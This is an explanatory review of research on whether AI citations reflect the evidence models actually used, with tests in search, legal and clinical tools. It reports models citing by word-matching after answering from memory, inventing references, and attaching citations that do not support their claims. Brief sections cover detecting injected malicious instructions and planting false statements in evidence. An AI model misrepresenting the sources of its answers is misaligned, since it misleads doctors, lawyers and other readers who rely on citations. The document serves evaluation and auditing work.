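The 84.1% in the third row is high because the researchers chose these 69 passages from those the original answer already cited somewhere. Without the phrase, all 69 keep their citations, and with it only 58 do, so planting the phrase made a citation less likely. Counting citations for the same claim removes this selection problem and gives an effect of 13.0 points, although 69 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

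The rate also depends on the material. For passages the model had retrieved but not cited, the rate was 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about web text.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both figures concern a phrase planted in a passage that was retrieved but not cited, and both studies used Natural Questions. But the experiments differ in several ways, so comparing the figures does not establish that the problem shrank by three quarters or that the first study exaggerated it.

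The models differ in size, training and developer, and the studies chose their phrases differently. Command R+ marks the exact words each citation covers, and Wallat and colleagues planted those words. Qwen doesn't mark them, so Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most letters, which may not be the ones that most influence the model.

The scoring also differs. Wallat and colleagues calculated their rate only from cases where the new answer repeated the original statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total. For random passages, the model cited the planted one in 116 of 936 such cases, or 12.4%. Those 116 cases are 8.6% of all 1,344 questions. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the planted passage only by replacing the original citation. Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues tested, can cite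 several passages for one phrase, so it could add the planted passage and still cite the original.

The −15.9 also doesn't show that the 55% for passages cited elsewhere is an artefact. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, which is closer to the last row of the table than to the third. But they ran no control, so their figures don't separate the effect of the phrase from other causes.

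### Training for correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The agents' reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and, for one agent, steps in the search, but never citations. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a planted phrase in a passage it had retrieved but not cited.

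| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on web text, where R-Search was three points worse. The experiment would probably have detected a seven-point improvement, but it could have missed an improvement of two or three points.

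The agents had learned to run several rounds of searches, but the test gave them five fixed passages and allowed a single reply. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore applies to how the agents cite evidence they are given.

### What a moved citation shows

When a citation moves to a planted phrase, the model has chosen the citation by matching wording, but this doesn't show that the answer came from parametric memory. In the Joker example, the model may have read Ledger's name in the article about him, written the answer from it, and then chosen a citation by looking for similar words. The answer would then depend on the evidence, even though the citation points to the wrong part of it.

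Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their result: the model could have cited the altered passage because it was following instructions literally. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the claim after planting. Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of cases by hand to see how often this applies, but they haven't done so. They also always planted the phrase at the end of a passage, so its position may have had some effect.

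A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the answer depended on the cited passage either. A model could answer from memory and then match passages to its answer by meaning, accurately enough that four planted words don't change which passage it cites. It would pass the planting test every time, even though its citations were post-rationalized.

Planting therefore tests how the model chooses citations, while altering a fact tests where the answer came from. Abbas and colleagues use this distinction to explain why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. An auditor needs both tests to know whether a citation identifies the source of an answer. Failing the planting test is still a reason for concern, because if planting four words can change what a model cites, its citations are a poor record of what it read.

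### Estimating influence from many removals

A tester learns much more from removing evidence if they can obtain the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, because small changes in that probability show up even when the wording stays the same. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses these changes to score every sentence in the input.

They first split the passages into *d* sentences. A list *v* of ones and zeros records which sentences to keep, and

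f(*v*) = p(*R* | the sentences kept by *v*, *Q*)

is the probability that the model would write its original response *R* to the question *Q* given only those sentences. The method draws random lists, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and calculates f(*v*) for each. It then looks for weights that predict the results:

ln( f(*v*) / (1 − f(*v*)) ) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*_d *v*_d

The left side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The weight *w*ⱼ is the influence score of sentence *j*. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero.

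Suppose the method gives one sentence a weight of 3.0, another 1.5 and the rest zero, with *b* at −2. With every sentence in place, the log-odds are 2.5 and the response has a probability of 92%. Removing the first sentence lowers the probability to 38%, removing only the second lowers it to 73%, and removing both lowers it to 12%, so most of the response's probability depends on these two sentences.

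Removing one sentence at a time would need a separate run for each sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the input had 98 sentences, but 32 random removals were enough because only a few sentences mattered. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 removals, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time. Attention weights were almost as good for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents other ways to save computation, such as scoring sentences with a smaller model, but the scores then match the larger model's behaviour less closely.

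Random removals also help when two documents contain the same fact. Some of the random lists leave out both the cardiology note and the letter, so both can receive a positive weight. But a weighted sum can't represent that either one is enough, so it will overestimate the effect of removing only one of them.

These scores measure how much a sentence influenced the response, whether or not it supports the response, which makes them useful for finding mistakes. If the model misreads a sentence, a support check finds no evidence for the claim, whereas ContextCite can point to the misread sentence. ContextCite can also find malicious instructions hidden in the input. When such instructions changed the response, they received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

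ContextCite is less useful for recognising answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues ran it on claims from Qwen2.5-7B that they had already labelled by altering the passages. Its AUROC for separating remembered claims from the others was 0.507, no better than chance. They think this is because removing a passage removes support for an answer without introducing a competing one. If a model has memorised that the first iPhone came out in 2007, it still gives that year a high probability after the passage is removed, whether or not its original answer came from the passage.

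The best signal found was the change in the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages. It averaged about 0.79 across the six models, but it mostly reflects what a model can produce from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it still followed the altered passages in 191 of these. Even among the most suspicious claims, fewer than half came from memory. An auditor could use the signal to choose which claims to test by altering the passages, but not to settle whether a prediction depended on the evidence.

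### Tracing activations inside the model

A tester with access to the weights can examine the model's internal computation directly. At each word, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation patching, the tester runs the model on two similar inputs, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and observes whether the output changes. If it does, that part of the network carries information that affects the output.

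In June 2026, van Dort and Heuss used this method in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to study how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. Both runs ask for the capital of Uganda. In one, the document reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the model cites it after its answer. In the other, the document is an unrelated sentence of the same form, and the model ends its sentence without a citation. The researchers measured the model's preference as its raw score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus its score for a full stop. The effect of a patch is then

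score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

where each term is that preference in one of the runs. Suppose the preference is 6 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one activation into the second run raises it from −2 to 2, the score is 0.5, meaning that this activation restored half of the difference.

Many parts of the network contributed to the decision to cite. Early on, the model processes the name "Uganda" in the document and passes the result to the same name in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing the activation at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation seems to record that the name has already appeared in the document. Middle layers then add checks, and late layers raise the score of the bracket. Disrupting one important component removed more than 60% of the preference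 for citing, but restoring a single component usually recovered only 10% to 30%.

Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's internal representation of the answer ("Kampala"), but found that this representation wasn't among the strongest influences, though it played some part. They conclude that the model may choose citations mainly by matching names, in a process parallel to the one that produces the answer. Consistent with this, amplifying the relevant components by 20% recovered more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. A similar process in Qwen might explain why adding Heath Ledger's name to a plot summary led the model to cite it, though nobody has traced that case.

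The evidence is limited to one small model, mostly answering simple questions with a single short document. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so they lacked both the name and the answer. A document with the name but not the answer, such as a sentence about Uganda's lakes, would better test whether the name alone attracts a citation. Most importantly, the researchers didn't trace how the model produces its answers. Their results suggest that a citation can appear without a close connection to the answer, but they don't show that the answer came from memory.

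Other researchers use activations to monitor answers as the model writes them. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, measure the distance between a vector *a* for the answer, taken from the model's activations, and a vector *e* for the evidence:

D = √( (*a* − *e*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *e*) )

The matrix Σ describes how such differences usually vary, so an unusual difference counts for more. On biomedical questions, the distance separated supported from unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.942 in under a millisecond. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 0.948 but took about five seconds. The distance was least effective when the evidence supported only part of the answer. The monitor doesn't test whether the answer depended on the evidence. If the model learned a fact in training and the passage also contains it, the two vectors should be close whichever source the model used.

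### When passages and memory disagree

Altering a passage makes it conflict with the model's memory, so the result depends on how the model resolves such conflicts. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies whose results seemed inconsistent. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the first study, but followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, leaving other details that fit the original name, while the second used fluent passages written to support the false claim. Abbas and colleagues also swapped values in existing text, so their test may overstate how often models would resist a well-written false document.

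It also matters whether the evidence comes before or after the model's answer. Jeripity Venkata gave five recent models 450 questions, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the sentence came after the model had answered, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The first case resembles a system that retrieves a guideline before answering, while the second is closer to a conversation in which a doctor questions an answer and then supplies the guideline.

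In that second case, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the obscure facts but 53.8% of the famous ones. Instructions had a larger effect. The models almost always followed the sentence when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

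In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found similar instability in 31 open models. Their prompts make a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, as in the tests by Abbas and colleagues. But changing only the wording of the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Training after the initial stage also had inconsistent effects. It raised reliance on memory by an average of 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of the Ministral-3 model family and lowered it by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family.

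Some models appear to follow the passages only because they have not learned the answer. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no learned answer to conflict with one. A hospital that switches to a larger model could find that it follows the documents less often, because it has learned more facts that can conflict with them.

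Dependence on the evidence thus varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of question. The hospital can learn little about its own version from a test the vendor ran with different prompts, and it would have to repeat its own tests whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

### Following false evidence

A model that follows its evidence will also follow evidence that is wrong. If a retrieved passage dates the iPhone to 1967, an answer that repeats the date is faithful to its source but false. A model that doesn't give that date is more accurate, but its answer doesn't depend on the passages it received.

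*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* reports a small test of this in medicine. The researchers inserted 15 false statements, one at a time, into the evidence for a system that answers questions about rare nerve and muscle diseases. The system still answered correctly in 12 cases, mixed the false statement with correct information in one, and adopted the false statement in two. Both statements it adopted were about treatment. One was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease for which they are standard treatment. The other was that corticosteroids are the first choice for Guillain-Barré syndrome and that the usual antibody treatment doesn't work.

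The researchers attribute the 12 correct answers to the model's parametric memory, which they describe as a safety net. But the system normally supplies about 181 pieces of evidence per case, and the correct ones may also have helped. With only 15 statements, the true rate of adopting false ones could be between about 4% and 38%. The researchers point out that the system records the source of every statement, so a doctor could trace all 15 errors, though this helps only if the doctor suspects the answer and checks the sources.

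If memory did produce those 12 answers, the system would have failed an alteration test in the same 12 cases. Whether the model should rely on its memory depends on whether the memory or the document is right. A hospital wants the model to follow the new document when a guideline committee has halved a dose, but to keep to what it learned when someone has entered a wrong dose by mistake. Both documents contradict the model's memory, and the text may not show whether the change was deliberate. Training models to follow their evidence is therefore safer when someone has vetted the source collection than when the models search the open web.

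A model can also flag the conflict in its answer. Abbas and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-14B did this without being instructed to. When altered passages dated the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that year but added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error. It gave such a warning, along with the true value, in 25.7% of cases, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did. This is more useful to an auditor than a silent correction or a silent mistake, because it shows which claim to check. But the share fell to 7.9% when the false year was off by only two to five years, so warnings are least likely for small errors, which human readers are also most likely to miss.

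## How cited answers have scored in search, law and medicine

Most results so far come from systems that researchers built for experiments. Other studies have tested systems that people already use, including Google's search summaries and the tools of the two companies that dominate American legal research. Error rates in these and similar studies range from under 1% to more than 60%, largely because the studies counted different things.

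They also mix two kinds of failure. The cited case, paper or web page may never have existed, or it may be real but not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem".

### Invented references

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 23,000 links that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited in answers to research questions. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they concluded that the page had gone offline, and if it didn't, they classed the link as invented.

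Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rates in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report with about 113 links per question. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of links failed and 3.5% were apparently invented. For four of the other OpenAI models, every failed link was apparently invented.

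Rao and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked their software. But the archive is incomplete, so they may have counted some real pages as invented.

Automatic checking removes most failed links. When three newer models could test their links and replace the bad ones, the share of failed links dropped from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access.

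Invented references still reach the courts. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that now lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, so these counts don't give an error rate, and their growth may partly reflect wider use. But the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

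### Google's AI Overviews and other search tools

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places above its search results, with links to sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google returned an Overview for 7,583. The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

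In the study, 11.0% of the claims lacked support. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages contained the information. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages contradicted each other. One unsupported claim in an Overview was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while the cited sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.

Some of these errors may come from the test itself. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, so they couldn't check whether those pages supported a claim. If those sites supported every claim marked unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

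The test was lenient in that a claim passed if any cited page supported it. The typical Overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to search several to find the evidence. The checking seems sound, since two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the claims was largely independent of the credibility of the sources. Health Overviews did best, with 94.8% of claims supported, but there were only 74 of them. About half of all searches were about sport.

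In a study for the New York Times, the AI company Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches. According to The Decoder's news report *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Google's AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not verify through the links provided rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

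The two studies' results are closer than 11% and 56% make them appear. Oumi judged whole answers and, according to the version of the report in the Miami Herald, counted an answer as "ungrounded" if the linked sites did not completely support it, so one unsupported detail was enough. Only 41.9% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues checked had support for every claim, so 58.1% would fail by the same standard. Oumi's own figure for all Overviews, correct or not, is about half.

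Overviews in the Xu study had about 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³). The actual share is lower because the unsupported claims are concentrated in some Overviews, including 205 in which fewer than half of the claims had support.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center for Digital Journalism study published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the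 original article in the first three results.

The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some made up links, and others cited copies of articles on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations. The test measured whether a tool can identify where a text came from, so its results don't show how often the tools' ordinary claims lack support.

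### Research agents that write long reports

A research agent may run dozens of searches before it writes a report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link opened, then used an LLM judge to decide whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives results for six of the models.

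| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always lead to a relevant page, but the page supports the claim it is cited for less than half the time. Invented references therefore make up a small share of the stronger models' citation errors.

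When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which fact came from which page.

The scoring may exaggerate the failures. It applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to cover. The judge also assessed one citation at a time, which penalises claims that need two sources. This penalty may be larger in reports that combine many sources, which could explain part of the decline with more searching. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, used their own agent, so the scores don't apply to the research products that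 OpenAI, Google or Anthropic sell.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated where such errors begin in three open-source systems that divide the work among several agents. Some agents search and summarise pages, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Across 20 research tasks, they compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received.

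Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all of a search's results at once made mistakes in 62.0%. But the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or relying on a note that had no source.

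In those citation mistakes, the orchestrator had the supporting information but didn't pass on everything needed to trace it, much as in the citation failures that Buchmann and Gurevych describe. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of rewritten notes. These changes raised the share of claims that the cited sources supported by about five percentage points, a modest gain. The automatic checker used to diagnose the mistakes matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

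### Legal research tools

Legal publishers keep large, edited databases of cases and statutes, so their tools don't have to rely on the open web. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three such tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. They ran the tests between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

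A correct answer counted as "misgrounded" if it cited a source for a key statement but the source didn't support the statement or didn't apply. For example, an answer might correctly say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was misgrounded or contained false information, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or left key statements uncited.

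| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without a database. Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was similar to that of Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, it hallucinated in about 46% of its answers, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

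Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from the case *Arturo D.* as valid law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' ownership of the digital goods they made in the game *Second Life*, but the cited opinion only described what the defendant had announced. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

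Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any case marked as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad citations also removed the citations readers needed to check the claims most likely to be false.

In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't establish what the answer claims. In October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

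Later tests cover newer products but measure different things. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools that Westlaw and Lexis sell for comparing state laws, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%, both below a standard retrieval system from earlier research. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times, while Lexis's found only 29% of the laws it should have found.

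STARA, a research system that some of the same team had developed, scored 83%. It adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model reads it. Some of its apparent errors were omissions in the answer key, which US Department of Labor lawyers had compiled, and correcting these raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues made this correction only for STARA, so its original 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the other tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background information.

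Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) had a more favourable result. It compared ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both kinds of AI were more accurate than the lawyers, and that the legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness. The comparison didn't include Westlaw or Lexis, so it doesn't show whether their tools have improved since 2024.

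### Medical answers

SourceCheckup tests whether the sources a language model cites support the medical statements in its answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even for models with retrieval. Xu and colleagues describe what appears to be the same evaluation, from 2025, and give the proportion not fully supported as 50% to 90%. As with AI Overviews, this range can't be interpreted without knowing whether it refers to whole answers or single statements.

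The best results come from a system with a small, carefully prepared collection of documents. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built a system that answers questions using 300 guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). They divided the guidelines into 10,195 passages and gave the model the ten that ranked highest for each question. They tested several models on 70 questions with known answers. GPT-4.1-Mini scored the answers for faithfulness, defined as the share of an answer's claims that follow from the guideline text.

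OpenAI's O4-Mini gained the most from retrieval, rising 0.647 from 0.348 to 0.995. The other four models tested both ways gained 0.40 to 0.43 and also reached at least 0.98. Part of the gain may come from how the score is measured, since a model answering without retrieval can produce a true statement that isn't in the guideline text. At least one of the few points O4-Mini lost with retrieval was the judge's mistake, caused by the indentation of a list in a guideline on thyroid disease.

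Seven doctors also graded answers from two of the models. They gave GPT-4.1 an accuracy score of 98.7% and O4-Mini 96.6%. On average, each doctor judged one of GPT-4.1's 70 answers unsafe and three of O4-Mini's, although O4-Mini had the slightly higher faithfulness score. Most of the unsafe answers left out important details, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening, and a faithfulness score can't detect such omissions.

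The conditions were also favourable, because each question could be answered from a single guideline. The researchers didn't test whether the system would decline a question that the guidelines don't cover.

### What the rates show together

The table lists the main results by what each study counted.

| Study | Unit | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Link | Dead and never archived | 3.0% to 13.3% |
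| Xu and colleagues | Claim | Missing from the cited pages, contradicted, or in dispute between them | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, same data | Answer | At least one such claim | 58.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | Claim and one cited page | The page doesn't support the claim | 23% to 61% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer | False information, or a source that doesn't support a key statement | 17% to 33% |
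| Lewis, Thio and colleagues | Claim | Doesn't follow from the guideline text | 0.5% to 1.7% |

Neither figure for AI Overviews in the table can be soundly compared with the 17% for Lexis+ AI, although 11.0% makes Overviews look better and 58.1% makes them look much worse. The legal questions were deliberately difficult, and some contained false assumptions, whereas the Google searches were whatever was popular that day. The legal graders also looked for false statements and unsupported key points, while an Overview counts toward the 58.1% if even one minor detail is unsupported.

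Scores also depend on how much text may be used to support a claim. In the NICE study, the judge could draw on all ten retrieved passages. In the guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, each claim had to follow from its own short quotes, and the best model scored 78.3%. The same answers could get both scores. The first would show that the system seldom goes beyond its sources, and the second would show how often a reader can confirm a claim from its quotes alone.

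Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. On the 70 NICE questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.589 from memory, 0.883 when it could search NICE's website, and 0.991 with the prepared collection. Both searches drew on NICE's own material, so the last improvement probably came from how the researchers divided and searched the guidelines, not from better sources. These results and the legal tools' advantage over GPT-4 are good evidence that retrieval from a curated collection reduces unsupported claims. On the open web, about 5% of the claims in AI Overviews lack support even on the assumption most generous to Google, and the research agents did considerably worse.

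But a curated collection doesn't guarantee good results. The legal tools searched professionally edited databases and still hallucinated in at least one answer in six. A legal database has to keep overturned decisions and losing arguments, so a tool can quote a real document that doesn't state current law, whereas a NICE guideline mostly states what doctors should do. Narrowing the collection also limits what a system can answer. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, and 62% of its answers were incomplete.

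## What an expert's review catches and misses

Even the best tools produce some unsupported claims, so the last safeguard is an expert who checks the evidence before acting on an answer. This works only if the expert opens the sources and recognises when they don't support the claim.

### How often people open the sources

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) observed 21 people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Each looked up questions in their own field and on public controversies, using Google and one of three AI search tools (You.com, Perplexity or Microsoft's Copilot). On average, they opened about four sources with Google and about one with the AI tools. The difference is partly due to how the tools work. A list of search results rarely answers a question until someone opens a page, and the AI tools displayed only about four sources.

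How much people checked also depended on what they already believed. They opened an average of 0.48 sources when a question leaned towards their own opinion, as when a supporter of zoos asks why zoos should exist, and 1.72 when it leaned the other way. A doctor may therefore check least when an answer confirms the diagnosis they suspected.

Experts who do look find many faults. All 21 participants noticed citations that misrepresented their sources. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, a retrieval tool, a small set of relevant briefs and then put 100 queries to it. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including wrong references, missed legal nuances and incomplete answers. Neither study measured how many faults the experts overlooked.

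In everyday use, people check much less. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Professionals whose patients or clients depend on the answer may check more, but these two studies don't cover them separately.

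### Citations raise trust even when nobody reads them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one citation or five, depending on the group. The citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, although less than relevant ones.

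Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), where checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Answers with random citations that someone had checked scored 7.55 on average, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. So a random citation seems to lose its effect once someone looks at it, although the people who looked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

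### Whether sources lead to better decisions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions after reading an AI's answer. The researchers had made half of the AI's answers wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three real web pages, or both. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were correct.

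| Added to the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped whether the AI was right or wrong, while an explanation on its own made people more likely to follow the AI in both cases. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When sources were available and the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of this difference may be due to other differences between people who chose to click and those who didn't. Most people who clicked still answered incorrectly in these cases, although the pages were generally accurate.

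Those pages could expose the AI's mistakes because researchers had collected them separately from the text of the wrong answers and found them mostly reliable. A retrieval system's mistake is harder to catch when the passage it cites seems to agree with it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

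The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Situation and good response | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
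| CORA wrong, physician right: keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an on-topic citation that doesn't establish the claim may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified.

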